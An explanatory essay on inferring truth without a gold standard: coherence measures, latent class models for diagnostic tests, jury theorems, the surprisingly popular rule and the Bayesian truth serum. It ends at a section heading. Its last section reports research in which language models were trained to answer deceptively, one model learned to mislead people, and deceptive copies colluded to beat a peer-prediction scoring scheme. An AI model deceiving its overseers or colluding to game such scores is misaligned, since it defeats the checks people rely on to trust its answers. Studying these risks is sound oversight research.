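A set of reports is more coherent when their contents support one another more strongly. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) proves that no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the reported claims can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and each is somewhat reliable.

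In their model, each of *n* sources reports one claim, and all the sources are equally reliable. A source's reliability *r* is 1 minus the ratio between its chance of making the report if the claim is false and its chance if the claim is true. It is 0 for a worthless source and 1 for a perfect one. If a<sub>i</sub> is the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly *i* of the claims are false, then after all the reports:

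probability that every claim is true = a<sub>0</sub> / Σ a<sub>i</sub>(1 − r)<sup>i</sup>

They compared two sets of three claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of being entirely true before the reports.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, if r = 0.5 | All true, if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 17% | 61% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 15% | 65% |

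With reliable sources, two mistakes at once are very unlikely, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false. Set B does better because this is less probable in B than in A. With unreliable sources, double mistakes are common enough for B's 70 per cent to count heavily against it. A measure based only on the claims must rank the sets the same way however reliable the sources are, so it is wrong at 0.9 if it ranks A higher and wrong at 0.5 if it ranks B higher. Calling them equally coherent doesn't help, because one is more probable than the other.

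Erik Olsson proved a related result in 2005 for two witnesses who say the same thing. He fixed the initial probability that a witness is reliable, but let the claim's prior probability vary and let the witnesses' agreement change how reliable they seem. A specific claim, such as "John did it", starts out less probable than "John, Paul or Mary did it", but two witnesses are also less likely to agree on it by chance. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. Olsson showed that if a measure of coherence ever gives different values to two cases of such agreement, then for some initial probability of reliability, the more coherent case is the less probable one.

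Both proofs show that no single number for coherence ranks every set of claims correctly, but they leave a good deal of room for coherence as evidence. They are compatible with the view that two independent, partly reliable witnesses who agree are more convincing than one. Bovens and Hartmann thought the weakest assumption was that any two sets can be ranked at all. They found that existing measures avoid the problem for pairs of claims that are equally probable beforehand.

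Other defenders accept the proofs but argue that the exceptions are a minority of cases. In computer simulations by the philosopher Staffan Angere, nearly all the established measures gave the higher score to the more probable set in most cases. This is probably enough for everyday use if the cases people meet resemble the simulated ones.

Michael Huemer instead challenges the definition of independence. In 1997 he published the first proof against BonJour, but he later came to think that proof was mistaken. In place of the standard definition, conditional independence, he requires only that a second report be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first witness has already made the claim. He also weakens the condition that each witness is worthless alone. He shows that under his conditions agreement between such witnesses can raise the probability of what they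 say, but not that it must. Other philosophers would hold more things equal when comparing two sets of claims, but if they hold enough equal, coherence will track truth by definition.

All these defences are hard to apply to a single forecaster. When a language model answers seven related questions, it draws on the same training each time, so one false belief can produce seven wrong answers that fit together. Asking each question in a separate run doesn't make the answers independent. An examiner could come closer to the independence of Lewis's witnesses by giving different parts of a problem to different forecasters. One would estimate the chance that a treaty is signed by 2040, another the chance that it is still in force in 2060 if it is signed by then, and a third the chance that both happen. If the first two estimates multiply to roughly the third, the agreement is much less likely to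 come from one forecaster's false beliefs, though all three may still have relied on the same mistaken source.

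## Medical tests with no perfect test to compare them with

In C. I. Lewis's argument about witnesses, we know how reliable each witness is, but medical researchers often have to work out how reliable their tests are from the results alone. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of sick people for whom it is positive, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people for whom it is negative. In these terms, each witness in the robbery example had a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. The *prevalence* of a disease is the share of a population that has it.

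Ideally, researchers would compare a new test with a *gold standard*, a method that shows for certain who is sick. Sometimes no such method exists, or it is too risky or expensive to use on everyone. *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reports that about a third of medical articles evaluating a test used no well-defined gold standard. Researchers may be tempted to take a shortcut and treat an older test as if it were perfect.

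Suppose the old test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and the new one is better on both, at 90 and 95 per cent. Researchers give both tests to 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are sick. The old test is positive for 800 sick people and 900 healthy ones. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test is positive for 720 of those 800 and 45 of those 900. Anyone who assumes the old test is always right will conclude that the new one detects 765 of 1,700 cases, a sensitivity of 45 per cent instead of the true 90 per cent.

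### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without treating either as perfect. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations where the disease has different prevalences. They assume that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, and that the two tests' results are independent of each other among sick people and among healthy people (conditional independence).

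Each population yields four counts, but the fourth follows from the other three and the total, so two populations provide six independent frequencies. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. A single population would provide only three frequencies for five unknowns.

Let population A be the 10,000 people above, with a prevalence of 10 per cent, and let population B be another 10,000 with a prevalence of 50 per cent. The expected counts are:

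| Result | Population A | Population B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 765 | 3,625 | +2,860 |
| Only the new test positive | 585 | 1,125 | +540 |
| Only the old test positive | 935 | 875 | −60 |
| Both tests negative | 7,715 | 4,375 | −3,340 |

The researchers see only these counts. Hui and Walter estimated the unknowns by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. When the counts exactly equal their expected values, simple algebra gives the same answer.

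The populations differ only in how many sick people they contain, so the last column shows the effect of replacing a certain number of healthy people with sick ones. Subtracting enough of that column from A would leave a population in which everyone is healthy. Adding enough of it would produce one in which everyone is sick. In either of these populations the tests would be independent, and the first count times the last would equal the product of the middle two. If *t* is the number of times the column is added to A, then:

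(765 + 2,860t)(7,715 − 3,340t) = (585 + 540t)(935 − 60t)

This simplifies to t² − 2t − 0.5625 = 0, which has the solutions t = −0.25 and t = 2.25.

| Result | t = −0.25 | t = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 50 | 7,200 |
| Only the new test positive | 450 | 1,800 |
| Only the old test positive | 950 | 800 |
| Both tests negative | 8,550 | 200 |

If everyone in the first column is healthy, the new test gives 500 false positives and the old test 1,000, so their specificities are 95 and 90 per cent. If everyone in the second column is sick, the new test detects 9,000 of them and the old test 8,000, so their sensitivities are 90 and 80 per cent. Population A, at t = 0, is a tenth of the way from the healthy column to the sick one, and population B, at t = 1, is halfway, so their prevalences are 10 and 50 per cent.

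Researchers cannot tell from the counts which column holds the sick people. If they swapped the columns, they would get prevalences of 90 and 50 per cent, sensitivities of 5 and 10 per cent, and specificities of 10 and 20 per cent. These values reproduce every count just as well. Researchers exclude this solution by assuming that each test is positive more often for sick people than for healthy ones.

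The counts also show why agreement between tests is a poor substitute for their error rates. Each test is as accurate in A as in B, but the tests agree on 85 per cent of people in A and 80 per cent in B. Kappa, a common statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, is instead lower in A (0.41) than in B (0.60).

Other fields have borrowed the method. In 2025, *Unlocking plant health survey data* applied it to inspectors checking plants for symptoms of disease. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) describes an analysis of 411 American criminal trials from the 1950s. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair treated the jury's verdict and the judge's own opinion as two tests for guilt, and burglary and car theft cases as two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19 per cent of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted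 1 per cent. They also estimated that judges would have convicted no innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so that estimate is almost worthless. Judge and jury had also heard the same evidence, so the same misleading testimony could have fooled both.

### Three tests or several doctors

With three tests, one population is enough, because eight possible patterns of results give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived formulas for this case from the associations between the tests. Under conditional independence, the results of two tests are associated only because both depend on the disease, and their covariance is:

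covariance of tests 1 and 2 = π(1 − π) J<sub>1</sub>J<sub>2</sub>

Here π is the prevalence, and J is a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The three pairs of tests give three such equations. Multiplying the covariance of tests 1 and 2 by that of tests 1 and 3, then dividing by that of tests 2 and 3, gives π(1 − π)J<sub>1</sub>². The association among all three tests then gives the prevalence.

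The "tests" can also be people. Three radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. From these readings, Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4 per cent of the men had it.

| Radiologist | Healthy men wrongly marked as abnormal | Affected men missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% |
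| 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% |

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure for calculating such estimates for several observers:

1. Guess each patient's condition, for instance from the majority opinion.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the prevalence and each observer's error rates.
3. From these figures, calculate the probability that each patient is sick.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

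The procedure gives more weight to observers who seem more accurate. By the estimates in the table, a man has a 27 per cent chance of being affected if only radiologist 1 marked him as abnormal, and a 6 per cent chance if only radiologist 2 did.

Dawid and Skene applied their procedure to five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Each anaesthetist could confuse any grade with any other, so the procedure had to estimate 63 unknowns. Walter and Irwig warn that estimates of so many unknowns are likely to be unstable unless the sample is very large.

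Radiologist 2 looks like the weakest of the three, but Walter and Irwig point out that he might be just as good as the others. If radiologists 1 and 3 shared errors, they would agree with each other more often than with him, and those disagreements would make him look worse. With seven frequencies and seven unknowns, the data can't show which explanation is right.

### When two tests share false positives

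Suppose another infection can set off both the new test and the old one. Each test is still wrong about the same share of healthy people as before, 5 per cent and 10 per cent. But both are now wrong about 3 per cent of healthy people at once, instead of the 0.5 per cent expected by chance. Their mistakes about sick people remain independent. The expected counts become:

| Result | Population A | Population B |
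|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 990 | 3,750 |
| Only the new test positive | 360 | 1,000 |
| Only the old test positive | 710 | 750 |
| Both tests negative | 7,940 | 4,500 |

Researchers who don't know about the other infection apply Hui and Walter's method as before.

| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in A | 10% | 13.6% |
| Prevalence in B | 50% | 52.0% |
| Sensitivity of the new test | 90% | 90% |
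| Sensitivity of the old test | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity of the new test | 95% | 98.6% |
| Specificity of the old test | 90% | 92.9% |

The method estimates the new test's false-positive rate at 1.4 per cent, but the true rate is 5 per cent. The estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly, so checking how well they fit the data would not reveal the error. A larger sample wouldn't help either, because these are already the exact expected counts. In this example, the method would give an impossible answer, a negative false-positive rate, only if the old test shared more than four-fifths of the new test's false positives.

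The mistake could seriously mislead a doctor. Of the 990 people in population A who are positive on both tests, 720 (73 per cent) are sick, but the estimates put the share at 99 per cent.

The same thing has happened with real tests whose accuracy researchers could check. Pepe and Janes had data on 666 people who took three tests for hearing impairment as well as a gold-standard test. Spencer compares the error rates from the gold standard with those from the three-test method:

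| | Hearing test 1 | Hearing test 2 | Hearing test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, estimated | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| False positives, gold standard | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |
| False negatives, estimated | 15.9% | 23.8% | 10.2% |
| False negatives, gold standard | 33.6% | 37.5% | 24.9% |

In another of Spencer's examples, researchers asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a low or failing grade. From the answers alone, they estimated that the first question missed 2.1 per cent of the graduates who had received a D or an F. The university's records showed that it missed 26.2 per cent. This is probably because graduates who hid or forgot a bad grade when answering one question usually did so again when answering another, so their answers matched those of graduates who had never received one.

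Spencer builds on a result that John Uebersax published in 1988 to explain why such estimates tend to be too optimistic. The method divides people into two groups so that the tests are independent within each, but these groups need not match the sick and the healthy. Some healthy people end up in the group treated as sick, and they test positive more often than other healthy people. The estimated false-positive rate leaves out these misplaced people, so the real rate is higher. The proof assumes that the tests do better than chance and that, within each group, the results don't depend on whether a person is actually sick. When the second assumption fails, the estimates can also make a test look worse than it is.

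### How large the errors are and whether anyone would notice

Statisticians can measure these errors by simulating patients whose true condition they know. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated groups of 500 people, half of them infected, and gave each person five tests. One imitated a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the microbe from a patient's sample. It had a sensitivity of 65 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The other four imitated blood tests for antibodies, with a typical sensitivity of 65 per cent and specificity of 90 per cent. In some simulations, all four antibody tests were more likely to miss certain infected people.

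Keddie and colleagues analysed 1,000 simulated groups for each situation. When they wrongly assumed that test results were independent of one another among infected people, their 95 per cent intervals for the antibody tests' sensitivity contained the true value 80 per cent of the time. Their intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value only 8 per cent of the time, and the estimates were too low. This is probably because, when all four antibody tests miss an infected person and the culture detects the infection, the culture's result looks like a false positive.

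Treating the culture as perfect was worse overall. It made the antibody tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and the intervals for that specificity never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that assuming independence, even wrongly, is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. They do not discuss one exception in their results. When infected people varied in how easy they were to detect, the intervals for the antibody tests' sensitivity contained the true value 89 per cent of the time when the culture was treated as perfect, compared with 80 per cent when independence was assumed. If a culture has a specificity of 99 per cent, nearly everyone who tests positive on it is infected, which makes it a good standard for measuring sensitivity, even though it is a bad one for specificity.

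Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests under 504 combinations of accuracy, prevalence, sample size and strength of dependence. The first two tests tended to miss the same sick people. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent overestimated the sensitivity of these two tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and sometimes by almost 40. Its 95 per cent intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18 per cent of the time. With 5,000 people, the figure fell to about 5 per cent, because the larger sample made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the truth.

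Four tests in one population give 15 independent frequencies for 9 unknowns, so researchers can sometimes tell from the data that something is wrong. The best of three common checks detected a problem in 74 per cent of cases. Researchers also use these checks to find out which tests share errors, but the best check identified the right pair only 12 per cent of the time. It picked the third and fourth tests, which shared no errors, 65 per cent of the time.

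One example helps to explain this. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, and half the people were sick. Without shared errors, every pair of tests would have agreed 82 per cent of the time, but shared errors raised the agreement between the first two to 87 per cent. To fit this higher agreement, the model overestimated the accuracy of those two tests. To fit the other results, it then had to underestimate the accuracy of the third and fourth tests, which implied that they should agree only 79 per cent of the time. Because they actually agreed 82 per cent of the time, they appeared to be the pair with unexplained agreement, and a researcher who trusted the check would have corrected the wrong pair. The check worked well mainly when the two independent tests were much more accurate than the two that shared errors.

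Researchers can instead use a model that allows for shared errors, but they have to choose what kind of dependence to allow. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong choice can bias the estimates, and that with only a few tests, models with different kinds of dependence may fit the data about equally well. The earlier table of truths and estimates shows an extreme case, where the column for tests that share false positives and the column for independent tests predict exactly the same counts. *Latent Class Analysis* (2021), a review of tests for the parasitic worm disease schistosomiasis, reports that the main kinds of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and that giving patients as many as ten is usually unrealistic.

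Biological knowledge can narrow the choice of assumptions about how the tests' errors are related. Two tests that detect the same antibody are likely to share errors, while a culture and an antibody test are less likely to. Pepe and Janes argue that any assumption about dependence needs this kind of justification.

A better remedy is to find out the true condition of some of the patients, who then serve the same purpose as seed questions. *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that Albert and Dodd found in later work that even a small percentage of gold-standard results made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence between tests. In the invented example, researchers could choose 100 people at random from the 990 in population A who were positive on both tests, and examine them with a perfect method. They would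 find about 27 healthy people, because the tests share false positives, rather than the one or so expected if the tests were independent.

### What doctors could conclude about two infections

Pereira, Louzada and colleagues gave six tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, to 90 Brazilian blood donors (*A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, 2012). They estimated that blood culture detects only 38 per cent of infections and that 13 per cent of donors with inconclusive screening results were infected (95 per cent interval 5 to 26 per cent). More boldly, they claimed to be "100% sure" of a donor's condition when two particular antibody tests agreed.

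The model assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, although both tests come from the same manufacturer. Pereira and colleagues cite research showing that shared errors matter little when tests are almost perfect, but by their own estimate one of the tests was positive for about 13 per cent of healthy people. The sample is also too small for such a claim. By the formula for unbroken records, even a pair of tests that was right about all 90 donors could be wrong about 3 per cent of people.

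Conclusions about melioidosis, a bacterial infection, have a firmer basis because researchers have analysed the same data under several kinds of dependence between the tests. In 2004 a hospital in north-east Thailand recruited 320 adults with fever, who had a culture and four antibody tests: an ELISA (a laboratory test), an IHA (an older method in which red blood cells clump together) and two rapid tests for different types of antibody, IgG and IgM. All the analyses assume that the culture is never positive for someone without melioidosis. Keddie and colleagues added the model in the last column of the table below to earlier ones by Direk Limmathurotsakul and others.

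| | Independent | Dependence among the sick | Dependence among the healthy | Dependence among both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of culture | 61% | 60% | 74% | 67% |
| Sensitivity of ELISA | 77% | 75% | 82% | 80% |
| Specificity of ELISA | 97% | 97% | 88% | 95% |
| Specificity of IHA | 87% | 84% | 75% | 76% |
| Specificity of rapid IgG test | 76% | 74% | 62% | 65% |
| Specificity of rapid IgM test | 65% | 62% | 56% | 55% |
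| Predicted number positive on all five tests (actual number 69) | 49 | 63 | 49 | 65 |
| Predicted number negative on all five tests (actual number 60) | 55 | 50 | 62 | 58 |

The independence model predicts far too few patients with five positive results, as would happen if some infected people were easier than others for every antibody test to detect. The model in the last column fits best, but the next two fit almost as well. Given Albert and Dodd's result, a doctor would be wise not to rely on a conclusion that holds under only one model.

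Some conclusions hold in all four columns. Of the antibody tests, the ELISA always has the highest specificity and the rapid IgM test the lowest. The culture misses between about a quarter and two-fifths of infections, although the third column's estimate is very uncertain, with an interval for sensitivity from 59 to 97 per cent.

Suppose a doctor thinks, before any test, that a patient has a 50 per cent chance of melioidosis. If the culture is negative, the chance is still between 21 and 29 per cent, depending on the model, so the doctor can't rule out the disease. A positive ELISA on its own raises the chance from 50 per cent to between 87 and 96 per cent, while a positive rapid IgM test raises it only to between 63 and 70 per cent. The doctor can't combine the ELISA and the rapid test as if they were independent, because an infection that one test detects easily is probably easy for the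 other to detect, and a healthy person who tests positive on one may well test positive on both.

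## Crowds in which the majority is wrong

A doctor who combines several tests can use estimates of how often each one is wrong, but someone who asks a crowd a question usually has no such estimates for its members, so she counts votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved when this works. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same probability of choosing the right one, and the votes are independent. As the crowd grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty if each voter's probability is above one half, but falls if it is below one half.

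| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Real voters are seldom independent. They may rely on the same evidence. In an example from Mercier and Morin's *Majority rules* (2019), two friends both call an acquaintance rude after seeing the same incident.

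Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that Condorcet's two requirements, independence and competence, are in basic tension. Suppose 60 per cent of questions are straightforward and 40 per cent are misleading. Each person has a 90 per cent chance of being right about a straightforward question and a 40 per cent chance with a misleading one. Votes are independent once the kind of question is fixed, but voters are not competent on misleading questions. One person alone is right 70 per cent of the time, and a majority of three is right 72 per cent of the time. A huge crowd gets almost every straightforward question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so it is right only about 60 per cent of the time.

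Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the claim that huge groups are infallible, but defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. The example shows that even the weaker claim can fail if misleading questions are common. We can't tell from the votes alone whether a question is misleading. The voters' confidence doesn't settle it either, since Koriat found that people tend to be more confident when they choose the popular answer.

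### The answer that is more popular than predicted

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. Their rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the crowd predicted on average.

Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If 65 per cent say "yes", and people predict on average that 75 per cent will, then "no" gets 35 per cent of the votes against a predicted 25 per cent. The rule therefore gives "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

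People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania usually also know that Philadelphia is larger and more famous, so they can see why others will think Philadelphia is the capital. People who have only heard of Philadelphia have no such reason to expect disagreement. In Prelec and colleagues' data, those who said Philadelphia was the capital thought almost everyone would agree, while those who said it wasn't expected to be in the minority.

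The proof involves two possible worlds. Suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 per cent say yes if it isn't. Everyone knows both figures but not which world they live in, so everyone predicts that between 65 and 90 per cent will say yes. Unless everyone is already certain of the truth, the average prediction must be above 65 per cent, the share who actually say yes.

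Votes and confidence can't replace the predictions, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues proved this by constructing two questions with the same votes and confidence but different right answers. The invented figures below follow the same pattern, with "Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina?" as the second question.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
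| Probability of "yes" on the evidence everyone shares | 44% | 31% |
| Share who would say yes if "yes" were right | 90% | 65% |
| Share who would say yes if "no" were right | 65% | 27% |
| Share who actually say yes | 65% | 65% |
| Probability of "yes" according to those who say yes | 52% | 52% |
| Probability of "yes" according to those who say no | 18% | 18% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 75% | 42% |

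Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of 52 and 18 per cent. For someone inclined to say that Philadelphia is the capital, the calculation is 0.44 × 0.9 ÷ (0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.65) = 0.52. She therefore predicts that 0.52 × 90 + 0.48 × 65 = 78 per cent of people will say yes. Someone inclined to say no predicts about 70 per cent. An examiner who doesn't know the capitals can tell only from the last row of the table that the majority is wrong about Philadelphia and right about Columbia.

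The theorem for two answers assumes an unlimited number of people who apply Bayes' rule correctly, start from the same shared evidence, and know how people would vote in each world. It also assumes that not everyone votes for the right answer and that people's private evidence is conditionally independent. The rule still works under some departures from these assumptions, such as when people consider only the world they think more likely when they predict the votes. If people can't predict the votes and say 50 per cent, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote.

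Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. It made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48 per cent fewer on state capitals and 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge. On the items where they also measured confidence, it made 24 per cent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

These figures probably overstate the benefit on ordinary questions. In the capitals test, people judged whether each state's largest city was its capital, a question that invites the Philadelphia mistake. For the other test, the researchers deliberately chose 80 general-knowledge questions, about half of which the majority had got wrong in a pilot. Even so, the improvement on those questions was small, perhaps because most of the average predictions were between 40 and 60 per cent, which left the rule little chance to overturn a majority.

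Their test on modern art shows another way a majority can be wrong. Gallery professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of saying yes, but the majority said yes only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and allowed for it, so adding up their votes counted this one fact many times. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

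### The Bayesian truth serum

Someone who wants "no" to win could cheat by predicting that very few people will say no. Prelec had published a scoring rule in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*, that discourages this kind of dishonesty. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score of a person who chooses answer *j* as:

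score = log(x<sub>j</sub> / y<sub>j</sub>) + α Σ x<sub>k</sub> log(p<sub>k</sub> / x<sub>k</sub>)

Here x<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who gave answer *k*, y<sub>k</sub> is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p<sub>k</sub> is the person's own prediction. The first term rewards an answer for being surprisingly popular. The second is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

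In the Philadelphia example, the first term of the score is about 0.35 for "no" and −0.14 for "yes". But someone who believes "yes" doesn't know this when she answers. She thinks there is a 52 per cent chance that 90 per cent of people say yes, in which case "yes" would be the surprisingly popular answer. She therefore expects 0.01 from saying yes and −0.26 from saying no. Someone who believes "no" expects 0.14 from saying no and −0.09 from saying yes. Under the serum, people therefore expect to do best by saying what they believe, whether or not it is true, provided that the others are honest too.

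Frank and colleagues tested the Bayesian truth serum on thousands of online workers. In one experiment, people flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have averaged 50 per cent tails, but the group without the serum reported 43 per cent. In the other group, the researchers announced that an algorithm would score truthfulness and that the top third would receive 50 cents. That group reported 47 per cent tails.

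In a second experiment, people earned more for reporting higher dice rolls. A statistic measuring how far their reports differed from fair dice rolls was 387 without the serum. With the serum, it was 148 when the researchers only announced the scoring and 101 when people could also see the score for each option. The difference between the two serum groups was not statistically significant.

The announcement may therefore have caused most of the effect. The researchers never explained the formula, and people may have feared that the algorithm would catch them. When everyone knows the coin is fair, an honest person also can't learn anything about other people's flips from her own, so the formula gives her no particular reason to report hers truthfully. Frank and colleagues did find that people who reported more heads predicted more heads from others, but this could be because people who cheat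 expect others to cheat.

### Where the rule helps little

Predictions of future events are a harder test of the surprisingly popular rule than questions about state capitals, because nobody in the crowd knows the answer. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) asked students to predict American football games, online workers to predict the 2018 US midterm elections, and a group of mostly basketball fans to predict basketball games. They compared the results with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

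| Events and forecasters | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races, all workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
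| The same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, whole group | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule did slightly better than the other ways of combining votes when the forecasters had scored as knowledgeable on an objective test. It beat a simple majority by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 races and 6.5 basketball games (a tie counts as half), which could easily be luck. It did clearly worse among people who only called themselves experts. An earlier football study by Lee and colleagues, which Rutchick and colleagues set out to repeat, also used self-described experts. In that study, the rule beat FiveThirtyEight but lost to a simple majority.

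No known fact settles who will win a football game in the way that knowing Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania settles the question about the capital. Informed fans have somewhat better evidence than other people, but they can't be sure who will win and may not be able to foresee a mistake that many others make.

The rule cannot help if nobody in the crowd has any relevant evidence. Suppose no one had heard of Harrisburg, and 35 per cent said no by guessing. They would have done so whether or not Philadelphia was the capital, so "no" could be surprisingly popular only because people had predicted the guesses badly. If the crowd's evidence is misleading, the rule will favour the answer that best fits it. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding "given current evidence" to questions such as whether global temperature will rise by more than a certain amount. This makes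 the question fairer to the crowd, but the answer may still differ from what will happen, which is what someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know.

Results for people may not carry over to language models either. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which studies how to combine language models' answers, proves that under its own assumptions the surprisingly popular rule does worse on average than a majority vote. In one example, the majority is right with probability 7/8 and the surprisingly popular answer with probability 3/4.

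### Scoring language models by how well they predict one another

The truth serum asks people to predict one another's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead uses a separate language model to make the predictions. This model is called the expert, although it may be far weaker than the models whose answers it helps to score. The method is a form of *peer prediction*, a family of methods that reward an answer for helping to predict other people's answers.

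Several models answer the same question. The expert first calculates how probable one model's answer (the target) is from the question alone, and then how probable it is after reading another model's answer (the source). The source receives:

score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses the same amount. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models, and nobody tells the expert which answer is right. The idea is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who misses the trick can't foresee the right solution.

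Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models tended to score higher. They also trained the smallest model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Retraining on the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model that assessed the answers directly worked less well.

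Qiu and colleagues claim that peer prediction resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the models it is scoring. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than a hundred times larger than the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one does more damage, whereas a strong expert can work out most of the target's answer with little help from the source. They saw the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

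Their detailed results are more mixed. They tried 36 pairings of an expert with two copies of a model, one honest and one deceptive. The honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the pairing. The best result came from an expert that was larger than the models it was scoring.

The scores were also a weak guide to whether a particular answer was correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter direct judge. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong, but that doesn't explain why one was negative. When they averaged the results by topic, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An examiner would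 therefore need seed questions from the relevant subject before relying on the scores.

Two theorems support the theoretical case for resistance to deception. The first assumes that all the models, including the experts, start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under that assumption, no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. The second allows their beliefs to differ within limits but requires large numbers of participants and experts drawn from the same population. Both theorems are about incentives, so they apply most directly to models that have been trained on the scores or that reason about how to raise them.

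Neither theorem rules out collusion. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

In these theorems, an honest answer is whatever the model believes. If several models have learned the same false fact from the same web pages, each model's honest answer makes the others' answers easier to predict, so all of them can score well.

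## Measured constants in physics and the agreement of separate methods

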